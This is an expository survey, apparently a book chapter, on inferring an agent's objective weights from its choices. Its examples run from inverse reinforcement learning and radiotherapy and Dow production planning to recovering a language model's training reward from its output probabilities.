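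Some ranges have no upper limit. For example, an agent in Deep Sea Treasure that takes treasure 1 could have any rate of at least 6.83 units per step. Doubling all the treasures doubles the break-even rate, so the observer can keep doubling them until the agent goes for the farthest treasure, and then start halving the range. If the agent's rate is 10, one doubling gives a range of 6.83 to 13.67. Multiplying the original treasures by 1.5 then narrows it to 6.83 to 10.25.

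Four objectives have three exchange rates, so thirty questions would narrow each rate about a thousandfold. But the observer must be able to vary the objectives separately. For example, the weight on a toll stays unknown until some environment has routes with different tolls.

### Choosing environments

Amin and Singh use the same idea when every state has its own unknown reward. They prove that any two rewards that differ by more than a constant and a scale lead to different optimal behavior in some environment. Suppose two rewards, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, have the same best and worst states but still differ. Then there is a state worth less than some number p under one reward and more than p under the other. The observer lets the agent choose between staying in that state forever and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. The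 coin toss that separated the corridor rewards (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.9, 1) is a gamble of this kind, with p = 0.5.

Their first algorithm assumes that the observer can set the transition probabilities freely. It begins by finding the best state. The observer groups the states into pairs and lets the agent either stay in its current state or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which state is at least as good as the other. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each environment halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the worst state.

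The observer then places every other state between these two by repeatedly halving the range for p. In the corridor, an agent with rewards (0, 0.9, 1) stays in the middle when the gamble has a 50, 75 or 87.5 percent chance of state 3, but takes the gamble when the chance is about 94 or 91 percent. After these five environments, the observer knows that the middle state's reward is between 0.875 and 0.906.

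The search runs in all states at once, so the number of environments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the allowed error. For 100 states, seven environments are enough to find the best state, seven more to find the worst, and ten more to place the other 98 within a thousandth of the full range.

Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic. Their second algorithm chooses from a fixed collection of environments. In each round, it picks the one that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of the consistent set, whatever the agent does. This greedy rule works well because an environment never removes more volume late in the sequence than it would have removed earlier. If the best strategy can guarantee some reduction with n environments, the greedy rule needs at most about 4.6n to guarantee a reduction that falls short of it by no more than 1 percent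 of the total volume. Even when the volume is small, the observer may not know every reward precisely, because a thin set can still be long in one direction.

They tested this rule on mazes of 10 by 10 cells in which the observer could only place walls. Walls change the distances to rewards, and the agent's choices between rewards at different distances can reveal their relative values. For example, with their discount factor of 0.8, if an agent prefers a reward 4 steps away to one 11 steps away, the nearer reward must be worth at least 0.8^7, or 21 percent, of the other. In each simulation, one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The observer saw the agent's whole policy in each maze. The table gives the largest error in any cell's reward, averaged over 20 simulations.

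| Environments | Largest error |
|---|---|
| One maze, best result of many attempts | more than 5 |
| 25 mazes, best random method | 0.97 |
| 16 mazes, greedy choice | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes, greedy choice | 0.27 |

An error of 0.27 is small compared with the main prize but more than a quarter of each smaller one. Part of the accuracy may also come from the final step, which uses a version of Ng and Russell's rule to choose among the remaining reward functions. That rule prefers rewards of zero, and 94 of the 100 true rewards in these mazes were zero.

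Amin and Singh continued this work with Nan Jiang in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, both papers show that if a reward depends only on the state, observing the agent in suitably chosen environments identifies it up to an additive constant and a scale factor.

### Two environments for a softmax agent

A perfect optimizer's choice between two options gives only a yes or no, so the observer needs many environments. A softmax agent may need only two. In one environment, its policy leaves the value v(s) of every state free. If the observer also sees the agent in a second environment with the same states, actions and reward, the reward must fit both policies, so

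λ log π1(a|s) + v1(s) − γ1 E1[v1(s')] = λ log π2(a|s) + v2(s) − γ2 E2[v2(s')]

for every state and action. The subscripts stand for the two environments, which may differ in their transition probabilities, their discount factors or both. With n states and k actions, these are n × k equations for 2n unknown values.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* calls the pair value-distinguishing if the equation

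w1(s) − γ1 E1[w1(s')] = w2(s) − γ2 E2[w2(s')]

can hold for all states and actions only when w1 or w2 is constant. Each side is a shaping term. The condition therefore means that no change to the reward, apart from adding a constant, is potential shaping in both environments at once. If it holds, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant, given the temperature.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a test that a computer can run. They build a matrix with one row for each state and action and two columns for each of the n states, one per environment. The entries are the coefficients of the values in the equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank can't be 2n, because a constant added to the reward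 can't be detected.

An example with two rooms, A and B, shows how the test works. At each step, the agent either stays in its room or moves to the other. The discount factor is 0.9 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. If the agent doesn't otherwise discount, an observer can create both environments for the same agent by ending each session at random, with a 10 percent chance per step in the first and a 50 percent chance in the second.

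| Action | v1(A) | v1(B) | v2(A) | v2(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Move from A to B | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Move from B to A | −0.9 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

The first three rows are independent, so the rank is at least 3. Five times the sum of the first two columns equals the sum of the last two, so the rank is less than 4. The rank is therefore 3, which is 2 × 2 − 1, and the observer can recover the reward.

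Suppose the temperature is 1 and the agent chooses each action half the time in the first environment. Apart from an added constant, the rewards that fit are 0 for staying in A, 0.9c for moving to B, −0.1c for staying in B and −c for moving back to A, where c can be any number. In the second environment, an agent with these rewards chooses B over A with log-odds of 0.4c, whichever room it is in. If it still chooses evenly, c is zero and the agent is indifferent. If it chooses B 88 percent of the time, the log-odds are 2, so c is 5 and the rewards are 0, 4.5, −0.5 and −5. In this case, the agent gets a high reward for entering B but lower rewards afterwards. The later losses exactly cancel the gain at the first environment's discount factor of 0.9, but not at the second's 0.5.

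The rank is also 3 if the discount factor stays at 0.9 but the door between the rooms jams on one attempt in five, so the discount factor doesn't have to change.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the rank is still 3, but the log-odds in the second environment are only 0.01c. The agent with c = 5 would choose B 51 percent of the time, and the observer would need a lot of data to distinguish it from an indifferent agent.

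A tiny error in the transition probabilities can also make the test misleading by raising the rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore look at the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it responds to changes in different directions. The smallest is zero because of the constant. The true matrix passes the test if the second smallest, calculated from the estimated probabilities, is greater than ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where ε is an upper limit on the error in each action's transition matrix. In the two rooms, the second smallest singular value is 0.33 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, which allows an error of 0.18. For 0.9 and 0.89, it is 0.007, which allows an error of only 0.004.

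All 100 random environments tested, each with 18 states and 5 actions, also had the required rank of 35. In a grid of 100 cells where the agent's moves randomly went astray, observing the agent at two levels of this noise was enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Observing it with two discount factors at the same noise level was also enough. These experiments used exact softmax policies, so they confirm the algebra but don't show how well the method works on human choices.

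The same rank condition holds if the agent's bonus for randomness is a strongly convex function other than entropy, as long as the observer knows which function. The condition does not cover the commuter who sometimes picks blindly.

### Things the agent cannot influence

Suppose the two rooms also have a lamp that switches on and off at random, whatever the agent does. If every step with the lamp on were worth 3 extra points, the agent's expected total would rise by the same amount under every policy, so its behavior would not change. Watching the agent in another environment where the lamp is on more often wouldn't reveal the lamp's weight either, because the agent still couldn't affect the lamp.

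Rolland and colleagues prove this in general. If some part of the state depends only on its own previous value, an unrestricted reward can't be identified from any number of environments, even if that part influences everything else. Economists often use such variables to represent, for example, the weather, customer demand or the stock market.

One experiment uses a standard model of a firm that decides each period how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital and its productivity, which changes at random regardless of investment. The model has 400 states, so the test requires a rank of 799. With two environments that differ in how strongly productivity varies, the rank was only 552.

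Knowing the list of objectives can solve this problem. In the model, the firm's reward is a weighted sum of its output, the capital it has left after depreciation, and its investment, with weights of 1, 1 and −1. A bonus that the firm receives in periods of high productivity, whatever it does, is not a weighted sum of these objectives, so an observer who knows the list can rule it out. With the list, the firm's policies in the two environments determined the three weights exactly.

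To test a list of d objectives, Rolland and colleagues add a column for each objective and rows that require the reward to be a weighted sum of them. They assume no objective is a combination of the others. If no combination of the objectives is constant, a rank of 2n + d means the observer can recover the weights exactly. For the firm, 2n + d is 2 × 400 + 3 = 803, which is the rank they found. If some combination is constant, like the total hours in a day, a rank of 2n + d − 1 identifies the reward up to a constant but not the weights.

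The requirement is easier to meet when the objectives are known, because the reward can vary in fewer ways. Two weight vectors that differ by u are indistinguishable only if u·f is a shaping term in both environments. One environment is often enough, and a second helps mainly with objectives that are shaping terms in the first.

Progress toward the goal in the corridor was one such objective, because every policy made the same total progress. If the designer keeps the same points for each step but the agent's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5, going straight to the finish earns 1.6 points, walking back and forth forever earns about 0.93, and waiting forever earns 0.4. The weight on progress now affects what the agent does, so the observer can learn it.

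### Predicting behavior in a third environment

Often the observer only needs to predict the agent's choice in one new situation. When the taxi fare falls to $13, for example, the commuter switches to the taxi if a minute is worth more than 40 cents to them. The first question about the express train had its tie point at exactly 40 cents, so its answer is enough to make this prediction without the other nine.

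Rolland and colleagues give the matching condition for softmax agents. Two environments are enough to predict behavior in a third if and only if every change to the reward that preserves both observed policies also preserves the policy in the third. In that case, watching the agent in the third environment would reveal nothing new about its reward. The condition holds exactly when the rank of the matrix for all three environments is n higher than the rank of the matrix for the first two, since the third environment adds n unknown values. If the condition fails, some reward that fits both observed policies leads to a worse policy in the third environment.

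The lamp satisfies this condition as long as the agent can't control it. The agent's preference about the light can affect its behavior only if the agent can switch the lamp on or off.

In the firm model, productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04 in the two observed environments. The condition held for a third environment, where the standard deviation was 0.6. The observer had no list of objectives and could not identify the reward, but the recovered reward still led to the right policy there. Rolland and colleagues also simulated a grid in which wind pushes the agent an extra step in one of four directions. After four environments with different wind patterns, further environments added no information, and the recovered reward predicted the agent's policy under a new pattern. They suspect that the number of environments needed depends on the number of wind directions but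 have not proved it.

A simpler rule applies to new discount factors. If one action's transition matrix commutes with those of all the other actions (multiplying the two matrices in either order gives the same result), observing the agent at two discount factors is enough to predict its behavior at any third. An option to do nothing meets this condition because it always leaves the agent where it is. The condition is not necessary, since predictions also succeeded in the windy grid, where the moves don't quite commute because of the outer walls. But prediction can fail without it, as Rolland and colleagues show with a three-state example in which the two actions don't commute.

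An observer who sees the agent in only one environment needs an assumption to choose among the rewards that fit its behavior. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study cases such as drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track, while the learned policy must work on city streets. They select one reward by fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen policy.

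This choice can determine the prediction. In the two rooms, an observer who sees the agent choose evenly at a discount factor of 0.9 might assume that staying is worth zero in both. All the rewards must then be zero, so the observer predicts even choices at a discount factor of 0.5 too. But if staying in B is worth −0.5, the agent will choose B 88 percent of the time at that discount factor.

Hao and colleagues compare two ways of using the data under this assumption. The first estimates the reward and then plans with it in the new environment. The second solves the equations for both environments together, which removes the first-order effect of errors in the source environment's equations. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported the comparison. With unlimited data, both methods give the same answer, so neither can correct a wrong assumption about the reward.

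### If the weights change

All of these results assume that the agent has the same reward in every environment, which may be false. A driver may care less about safety on an empty test track than in a city, and a mouse values food less after several sessions of eating it. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching a single expert adapt to an environment that varies over time, as markets do, but they too require the reward to stay fixed.

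Halving the range cannot reveal such a change. Suppose the commuter values a minute at 60 cents when the observer asks the first question, and so takes the express. The range is now 40 to 80 cents. If the commuter's rate then falls to 30 cents, they will turn down all nine remaining offers, and the observer will conclude that a minute is worth between 40 and 40.08 cents, which was never true. The answers don't contradict one another because every tie point lay inside the range that was still open. Nine refusals in a row should make the observer suspicious, and a question whose answer is already known from the range would confirm the change. For example, a commuter with a rate of at least 40 cents would pay $3.50 to save 10 minutes, but this one would refuse.

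Softmax agents provide some checks of this kind without extra questions. In the two rooms, the four equations have rank 3, which leaves one condition for testing the assumption. If the assumption holds, the log-odds of staying in A plus the log-odds of staying in B is the same at both discount factors. If the agent instead gained an extra point for staying put in the second session, this sum would be 2 higher in that session.

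Other changes pass the check. An agent might be indifferent in the first environment and then, in the second, gain 4 points for every step it begins in B. It would choose evenly at first and then choose B 88 percent of the time. An observer who assumed a fixed reward would infer the earlier rewards of 0, 4.5, −0.5 and −5 and conclude that the agent dislikes being in B, when it has come to like it.

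A short list of objectives also helps the observer detect a change in the weights. If the observer knows that time in B is the agent's only objective, it can determine that objective's weight from either environment alone. The weight is zero in the first environment and 4 in the second, so the observer can see that it changed. If the observer needs both environments to find the weights, it can't make this comparison.

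Even a real difference between the two estimates doesn't prove that the agent's preferences changed. An agent with a fixed limit, or one that multiplies its objectives instead of adding them, can also appear to have different weights in different environments. Returning the agent to the first environment at the end helps separate these explanations. An agent with a fixed nonlinear rule will behave there as it did before, but one whose preferences have permanently changed will not.

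## Cancer treatment plans and factory schedules made by people

The agents so far followed their rule exactly, even when it included some randomness. People who plan cancer treatments or factory production rarely do. They work under time pressure, use rules of thumb and consider things that the model leaves out, so solving the model can often produce a plan that is slightly better on every objective. Then no nonnegative weights, except all zeros, make the observed plan optimal. The observer has to look for weights that make it almost optimal, and those weights depend on how the observer defines "almost optimal".

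### Weights for a radiotherapy plan

Radiotherapy planners choose the directions and strengths of the beams that irradiate a tumor. In prostate cancer, the bladder and rectum lie next to the tumor, so raising its dose usually raises theirs too. In *Generalized Inverse Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Cancer Therapy*, Chan, Craig and colleagues (2014) studied treatments from the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. Planners had designed these treatments by repeatedly adjusting the many parameters of a complex model and rerunning it until the plan was acceptable. Chan, Craig and colleagues examined whether a weighted sum of a few objectives could produce plans of similar quality.

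The method looks for weights that make a given plan nearly weakly Pareto-optimal. One way is to choose nonnegative weights that sum to 1 and minimize the plan's shortfall, as in Deep Sea Treasure. If the attainable scores form a convex set, the smallest shortfall equals the largest amount by which another plan could raise all the scores at once. Chan and colleagues show that the same kind of link, called duality, connects their model to Benson's method, an established procedure that starts from a given plan and searches for improvements. If the plan is weakly Pareto-optimal, the shortfall is zero and the model reduces to the standard one.

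A few objectives, with weights inferred this way, were enough to generate clinically acceptable treatments. The method also showed which objectives most influenced a plan. These results are good evidence that the weights are useful for planning, but weaker evidence that they measure what the clinicians value, since quite different weights can lead to acceptable plans.

### Five ways to measure the error

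Suppose a plan has two scores, one for the dose to the tumor and one for sparing the organs, and higher is better for both. The front has two straight edges, one from A = (10, 4) to C = (8, 8) and one from C to B = (4, 10). The exchange rate, w_tumor / w_organ, is 2 on the first edge and 0.5 on the second. A planner chooses X = (7.7, 7.6), just inside the corner at C. The table shows five ways to measure how far X is from optimal.

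| Measure of error | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rise in both scores by the same amount | 0.33 | 2 |
| Possible rise in both scores by the same percentage | 4.3% | 2 |
| Possible rise in the organ score alone | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Distance to the nearest point on the front | 0.45 | 2 |
| Distance to the nearest corner | 0.50 | anything from 0.5 to 2 |

Each of the first four measures moves from X to the front in a different direction, and the rate it gives is the rate of the edge it reaches. Raising only the organ score leads to (7.7, 8.15), on the edge from C to B. Raising both scores equally leads to (8.03, 7.93), on the edge from A to C. The last measure applies to software that always returns a corner, so every rate at which C is best fits equally well.

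As in Deep Sea Treasure, the recovered rate also depends on the normalization and the units. Minimizing the shortfall with weights that sum to 1 gives the first row of the table, while fixing the organ weight at 1 gives the third. If the organ score were recorded in units twice as large, the first row would also give a rate of 0.5 in the original units.

Neither more precise data nor a smaller error would settle the question. The observer already knows X exactly, and for a plan at (7.97, 7.96), ten times closer to the corner, all the errors would be about a tenth as large but the rates would be the same. *Inverse Optimization* proposes a measure of fit, inspired by regression, that helps an observer judge how well a model explains imperfect decisions. But the weights can be poorly determined even when the fit is good, and near a corner they usually are.

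### When the fitted weights lose the tradeoff

A fit can also give an objective no weight. Suppose the highest organ score, 10, is achievable at any tumor score of 4 or less, and leaving the beam off scores (0, 10). A cautious planner chooses (3, 9.2). Raising both scores equally leads to (3.8, 10), where the organ score cannot rise further, so the fitted weights are 0 for the tumor and 1 for the organs.

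These weights have the smallest shortfall, 0.8, but they are useless for planning. They put no weight on the tumor, so leaving the beam off scores as well as any treatment. The planner accepted some harm to the organs to treat the tumor, and these weights don't reflect that tradeoff.

Positive weights can also lead to a plan unlike the planner's. Most measures gave a rate of 2 for X, and plans A and C tie at that rate. A program that computes the best plan for this rate may therefore return A, which has an organ score of 4, although the planner's plan scored 7.6.

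*Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* therefore makes preserving the tradeoff part of the goal. Its method searches for a weight vector that produces a weakly Pareto-optimal plan while preserving the intention behind the original plan. The paper measures similarity between plans by how well this intention is preserved, relates that measure to the shortfall, and offers a faster approximation for large problems. It demonstrates the method, which was designed for imperfect plans, on clinical data from prostate cancer treatment.

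### Several people treated as one

Two plans from the same hospital may differ because one planner made a mistake, or because the planners have different priorities. Dong and Zeng argue that observers shouldn't attribute all such differences to noise. In their triangle example, fitting a single objective to two groups gave the weights (−1, −1), the opposite of what everyone in both groups wanted.

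Requiring nonnegative weights prevents this reversal but can still produce weights that match none of the planners. Suppose half the planners choose A, which implies a rate of at least 2, and half choose B, which implies a rate of at most 0.5. If an observer fits a single set of weights that sum to 1 to all the planners, the average shortfall is 1 at every rate from 0.5 to 2 and larger at every other rate. For rates strictly between 0.5 and 2, the best plan is C, which no planner chose.

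If the observer knows who made each plan, fitting each person separately avoids this problem. Even without names, a population's choices can partly reveal how its weights are distributed. Suppose everyone chooses the best plan for their own weights, and 20 percent of planners choose A, 50 percent choose C and 30 percent choose B. Then 20 percent have rates of at least 2, 50 percent have rates between 0.5 and 2, and 30 percent have rates of at most 0.5. If each person's weights sum to 1, the average weight on the tumor is between 0.30 and 0.63.

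If people choose between two options that someone with a rate of 1 would find equally good, the share who take the option with the better tumor score is the share with rates above 1. Repeating this with pairs that tie at other rates gives the whole distribution of rates. The observer can use a different group of people for each pair, as long as each group is a representative sample of the same population.

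In a bijective problem, where different weights always lead to different choices, one choice per person is enough to recover that person's weights, so the distribution of choices determines the distribution of weights. This works only if the observer knows the objectives and the choices contain no errors. If people make errors, those with the same weights could choose differently. Seeing each person choose several times in the same situation would help distinguish errors from differences in weights, because independent errors vary from one choice to the next while stable preferences do not.

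### When the objectives are also unknown

Dong and Zeng's own definition of identifiability concerns a different unknown. They allow people's weights to vary and ask whether an observer can recover θ, the unknown numbers in the objectives or constraints that everyone shares. Let E(θ) be the set of all Pareto-optimal decisions when those numbers are θ. The true θ is identifiable if, for every other value θ',

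sup over x in E(θ) of (distance from x to E(θ')) > 0.

In other words, no wrong value may account for every decision that the true value can produce.

Suppose every household on a street sets its thermostat to minimize a weighted sum of two squared distances, one from 18 degrees, which saves energy, and one from 24 degrees, which is comfortable. A household that puts weight w on energy and 1 − w on comfort chooses 18w + 24(1 − w). An observer sees settings ranging from 18 to 24 and wants to infer the two ideal temperatures. Ideals of 16 and 26 degrees, with different weights, could produce the same settings, so the observer cannot identify the true pair.

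The weights are then uncertain too. A household that chooses 20 degrees has an energy weight of 2/3 if the ideals are 18 and 24, but 0.6 if they are 16 and 26. A household that chooses 18 degrees has a weight of 1 with the first pair and 0.8 with the second, so the observer cannot tell whether it cares about comfort at all. The observer would need another assumption to rule out the wider pair, such as that some households care only about saving energy.

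An observer may not even know the form of the objectives. Gebken and Peitz (2019), in *Inverse multiobjective optimization*, infer whole objective functions from decisions. Their basic method reverses the usual problem. It treats the weights behind each decision as known and solves for the objectives. If there are no constraints, the weighted slopes of the objectives must cancel out at the best decision x,

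α1∇f1(x) + … + αk∇fk(x) = 0,

where α1 to αk are the weights. If each objective is a sum of simple functions with unknown coefficients, every decision gives linear equations for these coefficients.

For the thermostats, the simple functions could be x and x². Suppose the observer knows that a household at 18 degrees puts all its weight on energy, one at 24 puts all its weight on comfort, and one at 20 puts 2/3 on energy. The three equations give

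f1 = c(x² − 36x) and f2 = c(x² − 48x),

with the same unknown number c in both. Apart from a constant, these are the squared distances from 18 and 24 degrees, multiplied by c. The equations do not determine the sign of c. A negative c would mean that households want to be as far as possible from both temperatures, because the slopes also cancel out at the worst decision. The observer therefore has to assume that each household chose a minimum.

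With noisy data, the equations usually have no exact solution except setting every coefficient to zero. Gebken and Peitz therefore fix the overall size of the coefficients and choose those that come closest to satisfying the equations. The remaining error measures how well the chosen simple functions can describe the data. They caution that even a perfect fit guarantees only that the observed decisions meet the condition. Other decisions may meet it too, so the recovered objectives can have a larger set of best compromises than the data show.

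### Production plans at Dow

Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, studied a plant run by the chemical company Dow that makes eight products, one at a time and in a fixed order. A production run of one product is called a campaign, and one pass through all the products is a cycle. Planners decide how long each campaign lasts. The data were 70 past plans, each covering 200 time periods. Several planners made these plans, but the researchers assumed that all the planners had the same objective.

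The researchers interviewed a planner to help them list seven possible objectives. One was the cost of holding inventory. Four were penalties for stock below or above a desired range at the start or end of a campaign. The last two were penalties for cycles of unusual length and for gaps in production. The researchers scaled the terms to similar sizes to make the weights comparable. They chose the weights that minimized the total shortfall of the plans plus a penalty that favors weights of zero. They fitted the weights on 50 plans and tested them on the other 20, and repeated this with five random splits.

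The model with all seven objectives predicted the inventory levels in the test plans better than a model with only the five inventory terms, which did better than a model with holding costs alone. Planners who cared only about holding costs would have kept much less stock. The researchers turned their results into 11 statements about how the planners think and asked an expert planner about each one, who confirmed nine. The table shows five of the 11.

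| Result of the fit | Interpretation | Planner's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No weight on holding costs | Planners don't directly consider these costs | True |
| More weight on shortages than on excess stock | Avoiding shortages is more important | True |
| More weight on shortages at the end of a campaign than at the start | The end gets more attention | False |
| Less weight on production gaps than on shortages | Planners carefully balance gaps against stock levels | False |
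| With weights that vary over time, more weight on shortages at the start | The start gets more attention | True |

The third and fifth rows contradict each other. The first model used one set of weights for all 200 periods, while the second allowed different weights in each quarter of the plan. In the second model, the weight on shortages at the start fell over time and the weight on regular cycles rose, which the planner also confirmed. The first model had averaged over these changing priorities, which reversed the order of two weights. Pooling data from people with different priorities can have the same effect.

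The error about production gaps probably had another cause. According to the planner, idling the plant very rarely brings a significant benefit, so the true weight on gaps should be much higher. But the past plans contain a few short gaps, and a high weight would give those plans large shortfalls. Dixit and colleagues suggest that something outside the model may have caused the gaps. If so, the low fitted weight reflects an unknown constraint rather than a weak preference.

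The planner explained the zero weight on holding costs by saying that planners control inventory through the desired ranges and never calculate these costs explicitly. The planner did not say that the costs are unimportant. The penalties for excess stock already discourage large inventories, so they overlap with holding costs, and a method that favors zero weights may drop one of the two.

The nine confirmations out of 11 are limited evidence. The researchers included regular cycles and continuous production as objectives because of discussions with a planner, so a planner would be expected to agree they were important. The interview also tested statements about which objectives matter more, not the sizes of the weights. When the researchers fitted separate weights for each product, the planner agreed that some products get more attention, but Dow did not reveal whether those products had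 the highest weights. A high weight on shortages could also mean that the forecasts for a product were regularly too low.

The planners put less effort into the later part of each plan because they knew they would revise it before carrying it out. The predictions were less accurate there. The weights for those periods may therefore reflect a lack of attention as well as changing priorities.

### Weights that improve on the decision

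Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, proposes a different aim for imperfect decisions. Fitting weights to them as if they were optimal gives what the paper calls compromise weights, which partly accommodate the errors. The proposal is to look instead for weights whose best decision is at least as good as the observed one on every objective. The loss is

(highest w·f among all decisions) − (highest w·f among decisions at least as good as the observed one on every objective).

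Here f lists a decision's scores. The loss is zero if and only if at least one of the best decisions for those weights is in the second group.

For the radiotherapy plan X = (7.7, 7.6), the loss is zero at every rate from 0.5 to 2, because C is a best plan at these rates and beats X on both scores. At higher rates the best plan is A, which has a lower organ score than X, and at lower rates it is B, which has a lower tumor score. The five measures in the earlier table gave different rates, but all five are acceptable under the new aim.

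One of Kitaoka's tests used a simulated packing problem with 20 to 100 kinds of items, each with an unknown weight. The agent started from the best packing and removed one unit of each kind with 20 percent probability. From 20 such decisions, a program looked for weights whose best packing was at least as good as the agent's every time. With 20 kinds of items and the simplest search method, it succeeded in 98 percent of trials using the new loss and 16 percent using the ordinary shortfall. With 100 kinds, the rates were 76 percent and zero.

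The study compared the two losses on five problems, using three search methods for each, and the new loss did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The tests measured how far the recommended decisions fell below the observed ones, which is what the new loss is designed to reduce. The packing problem also suits the new loss especially well, because the agent's errors only removed items, so the true weights were certain to outperform the agent.

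Such weights don't always exist. None exist for an agent in Deep Sea Treasure that takes the fastest route to treasure 50, because that route is Pareto-optimal but unsupported. Even when weights exist, they may fail in a new case. Kitaoka proves that the probability of this shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observations if the weights give a single best decision that outperforms the agent in every observed case. But with only 20 observations and 20 weights, the bound on this probability is greater than 1, so it provides no guarantee.

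Weights that produce better solutions than an agent's may also be unrelated to the agent's own weights. Suppose a planner divides up to ten hours between several tasks, and the objectives are the hours spent on each. With equal weights, every schedule that uses all ten hours is optimal. A planner who wastes time can improve the schedule by adding hours to one task without taking them from another, so equal weights always bring the loss to zero. Kitaoka proves that this also holds for a class of problems with a discrete form of convexity. A planner who spends nine hours on one task and wastes the tenth could therefore get the same weights as one who divides nine hours evenly.

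## Language models and their training objectives

Dixit and colleagues had to guess at the Dow planners' objectives because nobody had written them down, whereas the developers of a language model write down what they train it for. Anyone with a copy of the finished model can also calculate how likely it is to give any answer, so an outsider might hope to work out the training objective from those probabilities.

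A language model continues a text by repeatedly sampling the next word, or part of a word, from learned probabilities. After training it on large amounts of text, developers often adjust it with reinforcement learning. A separate program called a reward model scores its answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty for drifting from a reference model, typically the version from before this stage. If they use several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety, they can use a weighted sum of the scores.

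### Exact recovery from probabilities

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, let π_ref(y|x) be the same probability for the reference model, and let r(x, y) be the list of reward scores. For each prompt, the training tries to maximize

expected w·r(x, y) − β × expected log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where β sets the size of the drift penalty. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, trained models on an objective of this form with a single reward. The same calculation as for the agent with an entropy bonus gives the best policy,

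log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = w·r(x, y)/β − c(x),

where c(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The left side is the log-ratio of the answer. A perfectly trained model is therefore a softmax agent with temperature β, except that it starts from the reference model's habits instead of from equal chances. A whole answer counts as one action and nothing follows it, so the only free value is one constant per prompt. That constant cancels when the observer compares two answers to the same prompt.

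Suppose answer A scores 2 units more than B on the first reward and 1 unit less on the second, and its log-ratio is 0.5 higher. For another prompt, C scores 1 unit more than D on both rewards, and its log-ratio is 1.0 higher. Then

2w1 − w2 = 0.5β and w1 + w2 = β,

so both weights equal 0.5β and the exchange rate is 1:1, whatever β is.

The calculation requires the reference model's probabilities. Suppose the reference model produces A twice as often as B and C half as often as D. The trained model then produces A about 3.3 times as often as B and C about 1.4 times as often as D. An observer who looked only at the trained model would take the logarithms of its ratios, 1.19 and 0.31, and conclude that the weights are 0.5β and −0.19β. The second weight would appear negative only because the observer ignored the reference model's probabilities.

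The calculation also needs the reward scores. Without them, the observer learns that A is worth 0.5β more than B in total, but not how much of the difference comes from each reward.

Finally, training must have reached its optimum. If it moved every log-ratio only halfway to its optimal value, both weights would come out half as large, but the exchange rate would still be right. If it reached the optimum for A and B but the log-ratio difference between C and D reached only 0.2, the weights would come out as 0.23β and −0.03β. A third comparison can reveal such a failure. An answer that scores 3 units more on the first reward and the same on the second should have a log-ratio 1.5 higher. If it doesn't, at least one assumption is wrong, though the observer can't tell which.

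Developers can't easily confirm that they have reached the optimum. In most of Bou and colleagues' training runs, the reward and the drift leveled off, which shows only that further training had stopped changing the model much. They suspected that their smallest model had drifted too far.

### Samples from both models

An observer who can't see the probabilities can still estimate log-ratios from samples. Suppose someone collects one answer from each model to the same prompt and shuffles them. The odds that answer y1 came from the trained model and y2 from the reference model, rather than the other way round, are

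π(y1|x)π_ref(y2|x) / (π(y2|x)π_ref(y1|x)),

and the logarithm of these odds is the difference between the two log-ratios. In a shuffled pair of A and B, A came from the trained model 62 percent of the time. For C and D, the figure for C is 73 percent. With enough labeled pairs, the observer can recover the same two equations as before.

Bou and colleagues used data of this kind. They trained several models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each prompt, they took one short continuation from the trained model and one from a baseline. They tried to recover the reward as a weighted sum of features, which were numbers from the model's internal representation of the text. They used the logistic formula above for the probability that the trained model's text has the higher reward.

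The method returns a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single estimate. It starts with a bell curve centered on zero for each weight and narrows the curves as data come in. The data arrive in five rounds, and each round starts from the result of the previous one.

The recovered reward ranked the trained model's text higher in 75 percent of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and in 77 percent for one with 8 billion. In a second test, with a reward for helpfulness, the figure was about 73 percent for both sizes. These percentages are hard to interpret on their own, because the trained model and the model it was compared with can produce the same text, and even the true reward would misrank some pairs.

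As a stronger test, Bou and colleagues retrained the baseline with the recovered reward. The retrained model produced about as little toxic text as a model trained with the true reward. With the reward from the first round alone, the model wrote fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. With rewards from the second round on, its text was coherent.

The problem would not have been clear from accuracy on pairs. In a separate comparison, a fit from one round ranked 76 percent of pairs correctly, while a fit from five rounds ranked 75 percent correctly. Retraining leads the model to produce texts unlike those in the data, so weights that hardly affect the observed pairs can become decisive, as they did when the taxi fare changed.

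Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the logarithm of the distribution's volume, which fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five, a reduction they call dramatic. The 1-billion-parameter model represents text with 2,048 numbers, and if each has its own weight, the variance of a typical weight fell by about 29 percent. Exact updating in five rounds gives the same distribution as one update on all the data, so updating in rounds can't by itself identify more of the reward.

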